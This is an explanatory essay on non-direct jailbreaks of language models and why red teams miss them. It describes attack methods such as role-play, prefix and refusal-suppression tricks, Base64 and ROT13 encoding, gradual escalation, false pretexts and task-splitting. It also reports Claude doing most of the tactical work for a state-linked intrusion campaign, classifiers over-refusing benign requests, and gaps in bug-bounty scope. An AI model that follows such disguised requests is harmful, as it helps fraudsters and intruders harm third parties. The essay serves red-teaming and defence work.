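# Non-direct jailbreaks of language models: role-play, context manipulation, language tricks and malicious documents, and why red teams miss them

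## How models refuse, and how a disguised request differs from an open one

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. The companies that provide them forbid certain uses, such as help with weapons, fraud and attacks on computer systems, and train the models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the forbidden result anyway. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. An adversarial user is anyone, from the curious to the criminal, who tries to get a model to produce or do something its provider forbids, whatever their skill.

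### One request and the safeguards it meets

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to forge a residents' parking permit well enough to fool a traffic warden. Before the model replies, the software around it assembles an input longer than anything the user typed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure as a system prompt followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies in order, with special markers between them.

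The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the provider or the developer of an application, that the user does not normally see. It might tell the model to be concise, or to keep to questions about banking. It was written before this user arrived, so it probably contains nothing about parking permits. The model also does not always follow it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of these applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. The markers meant to show who wrote which text are unreliable. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, reports 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models could not properly distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted user input.

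How the model responds to this input depends on its training. In pre-training it learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, and so learns a good deal about printing, laminating and official documents. Later stages use much smaller sets of examples and human preferences to make it follow instructions. These stages include refusal training, which teaches it to decline forbidden requests and will very likely make it refuse the permit question. The model can use the whole conversation, including earlier turns and the text of any attached file, but it has no reliable information about who is asking or why, which often determines whether a request is acceptable. Anthropic makes this point about security work, where the same task can be an authorized test or a crime.

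A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs, outputs or whole conversations for misuse. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the monitors are versions of Claude. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of violation. When a monitor flags an exchange, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another option for its Fable 5 model, in which the system tells the user about the block and passes the request to a less capable model.

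What a monitor misses depends on the text it receives and the harms it is built to detect. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Other classifiers cover some of these cases, but a question about parking permits might trigger none of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers got past separate checks on inputs and outputs with exchanges in which neither side looked harmful alone. The company therefore moved to a classifier that receives both together.

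Monitors can also block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this band a safety margin. The margin leads to over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a classifier may block a council employee's question about how to spot forged permits.

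The last layer is action against the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Automated systems flag activity, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. OpenAI can then ban the account and the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for misuse that shows up only in aggregate. Account assessments can also affect what the model refuses. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

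The account layer would probably do nothing about one question on one permit. It would matter if the same account asked about permits, disabled badges and season tickets every day for a month. Much of its work also happens after the model responds, so the user may already have the answer by the time a reviewer opens the conversation.

Anthropic calls this stacking of imperfect safeguards "defense in depth". Anyone reading a test result needs to know which safeguards were active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards and states that these tests measure one layer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) instead audited four chatbots as deployed consumer products. It notes that a vendor builds distinct systems on one model, so a good result for the model or one product may not hold for another product.

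### The same request in disguise

A direct request asks openly for something forbidden, as the permit question did when first put. A non-direct jailbreak is an attempt to get the same forbidden result by changing the request's framing, history, language or carrier. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more formal definition, in which an attacker takes a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic response to P. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt therefore depends on the result the person wants rather than the wording. A novelist who asks for a scene in a forger's workshop, and wants only the scene, is not attempting a jailbreak.

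The permit question can travel by four routes.

In role-play, the user gives the model a part, such as a retired forger in a novel who is training an apprentice, and asks what the forger says while he works. Sometimes the user takes a part instead, for example by claiming to be a parking official who needs to know how the fakes are made.

Context manipulation exploits the conversation's history. The user first asks how councils print permits, then what wardens check and why they caught a recent fake, and finally asks the model only to put the pieces in order. This is a multi-turn attempt, in which the user adapts to each reply, whereas a single-turn attempt consists of one prompt and one reply. A user can also fake the history by pasting in an invented exchange in which an assistant is already helping.

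With language tricks, the user asks the same question but writes it differently. They might translate it into a low-resource language, which has little text available for training and usually little safety training, or use ciphers, odd spellings or slang.

In a document attack, the user puts the request in a file instead of the message. For example, the user uploads a half-finished craft worksheet with the steps for making the permit left blank, and types only an instruction to complete the attachment. A check that covered only the typed message would find nothing wrong.

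Users can combine these, and in the tests by Wei and colleagues, the strongest methods were combinations of simple tricks. A jailbreak is also more serious the more requests it works on. A narrow one might yield only the parking permit, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests on a given model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests for universality by checking whether one attack draws answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

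### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why disguising a harmful request can change a model's response even when the model can recognize the request. They tested these explanations on three then-current models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 harmful prompts from red-teaming work by OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked openly, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 to none.

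They called one cause competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Training penalizes refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model tends to comply. After that phrase, a refusal would be very unlikely in the text the model learned from. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful prompts under this attack, and 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. The difference is small, seven prompts against two, but another pair of tests gave a similar result. GPT-4 answered 25% of the prompts when given rules that forbade the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules were reversed.

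The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The clearest example in the study was Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but this was because it could not follow the encoding, not because of its safety training; 91% of its replies were neither an answer nor a refusal.

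Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a monitor that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Anthropic's newer design partly addresses this. Its first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, so it can use the model's own processing of the input.

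Role-play mainly exploits competing objectives. Wei and colleagues analysed DAN, a prompt widely shared at the time, which gave the model dense instructions for playing a character and had it open its replies with the character's name. Both make it easy for the model to continue in character. Unusual languages and encodings exploit mismatched generalization.

Malicious documents seem to use both mechanisms. An odd format may lie outside what refusal training covered, and a half-finished form also prompts the model to complete it. The closest attack in the 2023 tests was a request for the forbidden content as a Wikipedia article, which worked on 38% of the prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3.

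Context manipulation is the hardest technique to classify, because the study did not let attackers alter the message history and left multi-round attacks as an open question. If its reasoning extends to such attacks, a model that has already given nine helpful replies is somewhat more likely to give a tenth, which looks like a case of competing objectives. Very long conversations may also be rare in safety training.

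Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless control question framed as role-play. But at least one other method in the collection worked on each of the 32 prompts, so a red team could have inferred little about the model's resistance to other attacks from its resistance to role-play.

This account is based on models that are now obsolete, and because they were proprietary, the researchers could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Later papers still use it. Peláez-González and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the same two causes and add a third, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training has examples but too few of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the original two causes and tests mismatched generalization with compound attacks, on the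 hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often use these two terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. Asking who the attacker is and who gets hurt helps to tell them apart.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Someone who gets a chatbot to help forge a parking permit has what they wanted, and the harm falls on the council and the neighbours who paid for their permits. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that someone else's model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, a council employee might ask an assistant to summarize permit applications, one of which contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend approval. Here the employee is the victim. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker controls the user's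 queries, as in a direct attack, or a document, web page or other resource that the model will take in, as in an indirect one.

A malicious file can therefore carry either a jailbreak or an injection. It is a jailbreak if the user wrote the file, or knows what is in it and wants the result. It is an injection if a stranger wrote the file and the user doesn't know about the malicious content. The two need different tests because refusing the user is a sensible response to a jailbreak, but in an injection the model should still do what the user asked, such as summarize the file.

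These terms are not used consistently. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called this a misclassification. The 2025 edition classifies jailbreaking as a kind of "direct prompting attack" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user adds instructions to higher-trust ones such as the system prompt. OpenAI likewise uses direct prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override system or developer instructions. A report that mentions only "prompt injection tests" may have covered any of these.

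### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming means attacking a system the way adversarial users would, to find its weaknesses before they do. The red-team scope is the set of harms, methods, languages, channels, systems and testers that the exercise includes. Red teams most often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge, either a person or a model, counts as producing the forbidden result.

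The judge's rules can change the ASR a lot. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear, and did not score the answers for accuracy. When they put requests into ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 answered 16% of them, refused 22% and gave unclear replies to the other 62%. The ASR is 16% if unclear replies count as failures, but excluding them from the total raises it to about 42%.

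An ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of single attempts, whole conversations, or requests that a user may try many times. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, fifteen attempts give about 26%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since people learn from their failures, but more attempts still raise the chance of success. In a test of indirect prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an estimated ASR of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker had fifteen attempts per scenario in both cases, so neither figure is comparable to a rate per single attempt.

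## Who the adversarial users are and what they try

The number and kind of attempts a test should allow depend on whom the testers are imitating. A teenager with a prompt copied from a forum and a team working for an intelligence service are both adversarial users, but a chatbot that refuses to help the teenager may still help the team for weeks. Testers need to know what these users want, how skilled and patient they are, and what they have access to. This includes the account, the model and any attached tools, such as file uploads or a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands on a computer).

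### From curiosity to espionage

Curious users mostly want to see what happens. They have an ordinary chat account and little at stake, so they probably give up after a few refusals. Much of what they type isn't an attack. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) read a sample of conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON and from a website for sharing wild ChatGPT exchanges. Most were general-knowledge questions or attempts to find out what the system could do.

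Hobbyists treat jailbreaking as a craft and share what works. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes online communities that regularly circulate working prompts, and cites an earlier collection of 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Someone with no skill can therefore use a prompt that took someone else weeks to write. Shared prompts also stop working over time. When Mustafa and colleagues posed as experts with an academic reason for asking, most recent models refused outright, although the simple method of placing a harmful request among harmless ones still worked very often.

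Other people want harmful content for personal use, such as advice on self-harm, an extreme diet or messages to frighten a former partner. They may know nothing about jailbreaks and may not see themselves as attackers, but they have a strong motive, and some will keep coming back. There is little public evidence about this group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the illicit copying of models, but almost nothing that a person might seek for private reasons.

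Criminals want money, and when a model refuses to help them, they can try to jailbreak it, switch to another model or buy an illicit AI tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a market for such tools on English- and Russian-language forums, with free, ad-supported versions and paid subscriptions for extra features. Almost every notable tool advertised there offered help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware.

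State-linked operators want intelligence, political influence or weapons. They have staff, months to work and often many accounts, but they can still be careless. An Iranian group that Google tracks as TEMP.Zagros asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

A user's technical skill is a weak guide to how dangerous they are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The riskiest users stood out for what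 they asked the model to do, mainly hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a red team that tested only the chat window would have missed the product most of these users relied on.

### What 48 students tried

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome to try to break a model as a classroom exercise. Each student had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B-instruct, which was trained on Italian and English text. The model has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small by current standards.

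The students worked in groups on nine tasks. Six concerned gender bias, ethnic bias, private information, physically harmful information, other harmful information and false statements. For the other three, the researchers wrote rules into the system prompt, and the students had to make the model break an arbitrary restriction, reveal a hidden word or disclose part of the prompt itself. The students wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. The researchers labelled every conversation by hand with all the techniques it contained. Attacks succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%.

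The labels belong to seven families, which the researchers drew from earlier classifications and adjusted to fit what the students did. Two of the names have unusual meanings here. "Data poisoning" is a form of context manipulation in which the user fills the conversation with bad examples, false premises or small steps towards the goal, rather than the usual tampering with a model's training data. "Privilege escalation" means that the students claimed to have special rights, rather than the usual sense of gaining real ones on a computer.

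| Family | What the user does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Supplies bad examples or false premises, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story, game or research | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads, flatters, cites authority or threatens | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
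| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distractions, long text or a puzzle | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights or says the model has no restrictions | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the spelling, script, language or format | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Pastes in a trigger that software found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
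| *No technique* | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The last two rows are not part of the seven families. The rows add up to far more than 1,364 because one conversation can have several labels.

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of conversations. Role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks, with 331 uses, and in 240 of these the student cast the model as a different AI. Telling the model to disregard its instructions came next, with 244 uses, followed by giving the request a harmless-sounding setting, with 240. The harmless setting was also the technique students most often used alone. Of the 48 students, 36 tried it, and it was the only technique that contributed to at least one success on all nine tasks.

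The students' favorite techniques were not the most successful ones. Gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%), and short trigger phrases alone succeeded in 12 of 41 (29%).

Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that people combine techniques to make them more effective, and most of the conversations had several labels. But their figures are only weak evidence that combining helps. The most effective pair was dictating how the reply should begin and mixing a legitimate goal with a harmful one, which succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. Dictating the beginning had a success rate of 31.1% across all its combinations, so adding the second technique brought no visible gain. DAN prompts, which combine fiction with goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 cases, about the same rate as gradual escalation alone. The students also chose their own methods, so those who combined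 techniques may just have been more determined. Wei and colleagues' controlled tests, in which combinations worked best, are better evidence.

The ranking of the families is also uncertain. Attacks on the arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, so any technique that students used more often on that task looks better than it should. The numbers are also small, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation runs from about 5.5% to 15%, which overlaps with the range for impersonation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because that interval treats conversations as independent and each student contributed 28 on average. The difference between asking directly and using some technique is easier to believe.

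Minerva's small size also limits the results. A small model may fail to answer because it can't follow the request. This could explain why encoded requests did poorly, as it did for Base64 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A larger model might understand more disguises and also refuse more of them, so the success rates don't apply to a commercial product, especially one with monitors.

The students had studied AI, but they were hurried, worked on a set task and had no private reason to want the answer. They couldn't return the following week with a better idea, and they didn't have to worry about losing an account. Their choices are good evidence of what a technically educated beginner tries first, but little evidence of what a fraud specialist would try, or someone prepared to spend a month on one request.

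### Jailbreaks in ordinary chat logs

Chat logs show what people do when no one is instructing them. Creo and colleagues gathered 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, including large samples of general chatbot use and the two DEF CON events, to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. One would expect them to be if attackers had to keep inventing cleverer methods.

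A classifier sorted the conversations automatically by scoring the toxicity of each side. If both the user and the model scored above the threshold, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user did, it counted as an unsuccessful one, and everything else counted as normal. This gave 36,288 successes, 73,941 failures and about 2.1 million normal conversations. The researchers then drew a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and computed 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, how much the text could be compressed, how hard it was to read, how coherent successive messages were and how predictable the wording was to a small language model.

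With so much data, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the researchers measured how large the differences were. They used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap. Across 36 comparisons the average was 0.016. The largest gap was 0.20, for length in words, so messages from one group are longer in only about 60% of random pairs. The two DEF CON events differed more from each other, with a delta of −0.45 for conversation length.

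One collection also covers a long enough period to show change. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about level, but the toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. The researchers attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Creo and colleagues conclude that users' attacks don't get past a certain level of complexity while defences have been improving, and that the usual picture of an endless arms race is therefore wrong. They warn that published research could change this by giving ordinary users attacks they wouldn't have invented.

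The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Someone who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply counts here as a successful jailbreak, while someone who politely asks for malware under a false name, and gets it, counts as normal. Many non-direct jailbreaks would therefore be in the comparison group. The 12 measures also describe only the text of a conversation and cannot detect the plan behind it, so a forbidden project split into twenty plain questions would look like twenty simple messages. The dated conversations are from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before coding agents were widely used.

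People who push a chatbot towards toxic content mostly write like everyone else, so a red team that imitates them should spend much of its time on short, plain, even clumsy requests. The study also gives some reason to think that, in 2023, models got better at resisting ordinary users whose habits hardly changed. We can't tell from it whether organized attackers are still adapting.

### False pretexts in confirmed misuse

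Politely worded misuse appears instead in threat reports, where AI companies describe operations they have caught. These operations often use a false pretext.

In one of Google's 2025 cases, an operator linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini declined to give details. The operator then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a competition in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system. Google reports that the operator went on to open many requests with the same story over several weeks while working on phishing and other attacks. TEMP.Zagros also met refusals, and its members claimed to be students finishing a university project or said they were writing a paper on security.

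These cases seem to conflict with Mustafa and colleagues' finding that posing as an expert no longer works. The poses may have worked here because real contestants ask the same questions. Google says the requests would have been harmless if a real contestant had made them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's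 detection. Claude also sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

By 2026 such stories had spread to other kinds of work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group, UNC2814, that was looking for weaknesses in routers and other devices. It told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and invented a research project as cover. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, a user in China posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system, and a Russian buyer of restricted goods claimed that some German instruments were for civilian biomedical work.

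One of those cases allows a rough comparison between open and disguised requests. An Iranian operator was building phishing pages and malware, and Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. It gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. But a red team that tried only the direct requests would have measured a 90% refusal rate and missed the operator's more effective method.

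People often changed their approach after a refusal. When Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, the operator of an election-manipulation platform negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a researcher's bird-flu project on the company's stronger models, and the researcher spent weeks using two weaker ones. A service for other life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Some operators also hid their identity or location, or returned under new accounts after a ban. A red team does not imitate any of these people well if it gives each tester only one account, one model and one afternoon.

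These sources cover only detected misuse, so they don't show how much there is in total. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel rather than typical. Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts are only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the activity. A company can detect misuse only on its own services, and it is presumably least likely to notice the pretexts that best resemble honest work. Changes in detection can also affect trends. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of their year to 56.1% in the second, but they allow that better detection may explain part of the rise. The 110,229 toxic conversations in Creo and colleagues' collection don't give a total either, because toxicity is a poor measure of misuse and the data don't come from a representative sample of users. Threat reports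 can't establish how common a route is, but evidence that people use it is reason enough for a red team to test it.

### Four users for one test

The table describes four adversarial users whom a company could imitate when testing a general-purpose assistant that accepts files and includes a coding agent. The student resembles the students in Rome, and the fraudster and the intrusion team are based on the threat reports. The former partner is mostly conjecture. Uploaded files are the least documented route for all four, although Anthropic found influence operators reusing the same instruction files across hundreds of sessions.

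| User and aim | Skill, patience and access | Likely routes | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student who wants to see whether a jailbreak from a forum works | Little skill; one evening; a free chat account | Copied role-play prompts, commands to ignore the rules, perhaps a ready-made encoding or trigger phrase | Current public prompts, a new account and a few hours |
| A man who wants messages that will frighten a former partner | No technical skill but a strong motive; returns over many days; an ordinary account | An innocent reason or a piece of fiction, rewording after each refusal, slow escalation in a long chat, perhaps an uploaded message history | No jailbreak training, and one account for several sessions, with earlier conversations kept |
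| A fraudster who wants a phishing site and the messages to go with it | Mixed skill; persists while it pays; several accounts, a coding agent and rival models | A false job in security training, harmless-looking pieces of web development, half-finished templates to complete | Knowledge of fraud, the coding agent, file uploads and several days |
| A state-linked team that wants access to a ministry's network | Mixed skill but plenty of staff; weeks or months; many accounts and its own software | A sustained false identity as security testers, work split across sessions, reusable instruction files | Security experts, automation, several accounts and permission to continue for weeks |

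## What red-team scopes usually leave out, and why

To imitate all four of these users, a red team would have to test several kinds of harm over many days, with extra accounts, uploaded files and a coding agent. The scopes companies publish are usually much narrower. A company might test only whether anyone can extract instructions for a biological weapon, or replay a list of known jailbreak prompts and count the refusals. Both tests can be useful, but neither would reveal much about how the product responds to the fraudster.

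### Six limits on a test

Every scope sets limits, even if nobody wrote them down. For six of these limits, the table gives a narrow setting and some attempts that fall outside it.

| Limit | Narrow setting | Attempts outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Biological weapons | Threats to a former partner, phishing, forged permits |
| Method | A fixed list of published jailbreak prompts | A cover story that the user invents after a refusal |
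| Length of interaction | One prompt and one reply | Slow escalation, or a project split across several sessions |
| Language | Standard English | Low-resource languages, ciphers, odd spellings, slang |
| Channel | Typed text in, text out | Half-finished forms, coding tasks, requests for pictures |
| System | The model alone | Weaknesses in the product's file reader, memory or monitors |

When a scope excludes a category of harm, the red team doesn't test any of the four routes for it. If fraud is out of scope, for example, nobody will try to get a phishing message through role-play, a long conversation, a translation or an uploaded template. Good results on another harm are a poor substitute for testing the excluded one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing of leading models, explains that companies may design a monitor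 to counter only one category of request, which makes it much easier to get other harmful requests through.

A list of published prompts can cover every harm, but the developer has probably already seen the disguises it uses. If the model refuses them all, that may be because it was trained on the same list. A fixed list also can't include a story that a user makes up after a refusal, and the operators in Google's and Anthropic's threat reports relied on such stories.

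Testers often limit conversation length and language without meaning to. Opening a new session for every prompt rules out slow escalation, and writing only in English leaves out every language that the refusal training covered badly. Tests in other languages are most informative with the monitors running, because a monitor may work less well in a language than the model it protects, as the UK AI Security Institute points out.

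A product's channels include its outputs as well as its inputs. A request for a picture goes through different checks from a request for text, and a coding agent can act on a request that a chatbot could only answer.

Testing a model without the surrounding product can overstate or understate the risk. The product's monitors might have stopped some of the attempts that succeeded, but the product may also have a file reader, a memory of earlier chats or access to the web, each of which gives the user another way to attempt a jailbreak.

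Even a team that widens every limit on its scope may not test techniques in combination. A report could truthfully list role-play, multilingual and file-upload tests even if no tester ever uploaded a half-finished short story in Polish about a forger, which would combine all three.

### What AI companies ask outsiders to report

Companies rarely publish the full scope of their internal red teaming, so the best large-scale evidence comes from their rules for outside researchers. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company explains how to report a weakness and which kinds it wants to hear about. In a bug bounty, it also pays for valid reports.

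In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then searched each vendor's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the files where websites list security contacts. They found no disclosure channel for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

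The researchers extracted 140 mentions of specific AI vulnerabilities from those policies and noted whether each was in scope. The table gives the counts for six of these vulnerabilities.

| Issue named in a policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its replies) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
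| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are less solid than they look because the counts are small. The 27% for jailbreaking is 3 out of 11 mentions, and it would have been 36% if one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them. Three is about 1% of all 264 vendors.

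That lower figure overstates the neglect, though, because most companies neither accept nor exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found 115 vendors whose policies didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but such companies may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was one of them, and it patched a prompt-injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. The study also didn't cover internal red teaming or private bounties, and a company that excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty can still employ a large team to look for them.

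How a researcher describes a weakness seems to affect whether it is in scope. When policies defined a vulnerability by its effect on the system, such as access to another customer's data, it was in scope in 91% of cases. If an uploaded file confuses an assistant into revealing a stranger's invoices, almost every company with a policy on the matter wants the report. If the file leads the assistant to write phishing messages for the uploader, the same companies would probably call this a jailbreak or harmful output, and many would decline the report.

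Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports. These incidents involved 47 of the vendors and ran to the end of 2024. Content safety accounted for 41% of them, made up of discrimination and toxicity (26%) and misinformation (15%), although the researchers describe it as the majority. Only 5% of the vendors treated such problems as in scope.

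The comparison shows that companies invite few reports about a kind of harm that often reaches the news. It shows much less about jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak usually doesn't count as an incident the way a chatbot giving an honest customer false information does. The only person who knows about the jailbreak got what they wanted, so they have little reason to report it.

### The rules at four large companies

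In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws. The program's rules exclude jailbreaks, giving as examples those that lead to rude language or to information that is easy to find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). Indirect prompt injection is in scope if text an attacker planted can hijack a victim's agent, such as one that browses the web, and make it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The attack has to work at least half the time.

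OpenAI may therefore pay for a report about a malicious file that a stranger planted, but probably not for one about a file the user wrote. The rules also cover ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans, so OpenAI would pay to learn how the fraudster keeps opening new accounts, but probably not how he disguises his request for a phishing site.

The 50% threshold makes a report easy to verify, but it excludes attacks that succeed less often. An attack that hijacks only one agent in ten would still succeed about 100 times if 1,000 agents read the page that carried it.

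OpenAI makes two exceptions for jailbreaks. It runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join. It may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its bug bounty payments have since grown. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports that this maximum applies to exceptional critical findings.

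Anthropic draws a similar line. Its public bounty covers weaknesses in infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which people can report by email. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate bounty that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a model with Anthropic's current classifiers, so they test something close to the real product.

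They also sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps working attacks away from people who would misuse them, but it also prevents other companies' red teams from learning from the results and makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the testing was.

Anthropic has been interested in universal jailbreaks since at least 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that an earlier, invitation-only version of its program accepted only repeatable flaws that could produce a variety of bad outputs. The current program is even narrower because it focuses on biology. Under their standing rules, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would pay for a jailbreak that helped a man write messages to frighten his former partner, though OpenAI could make an exception.

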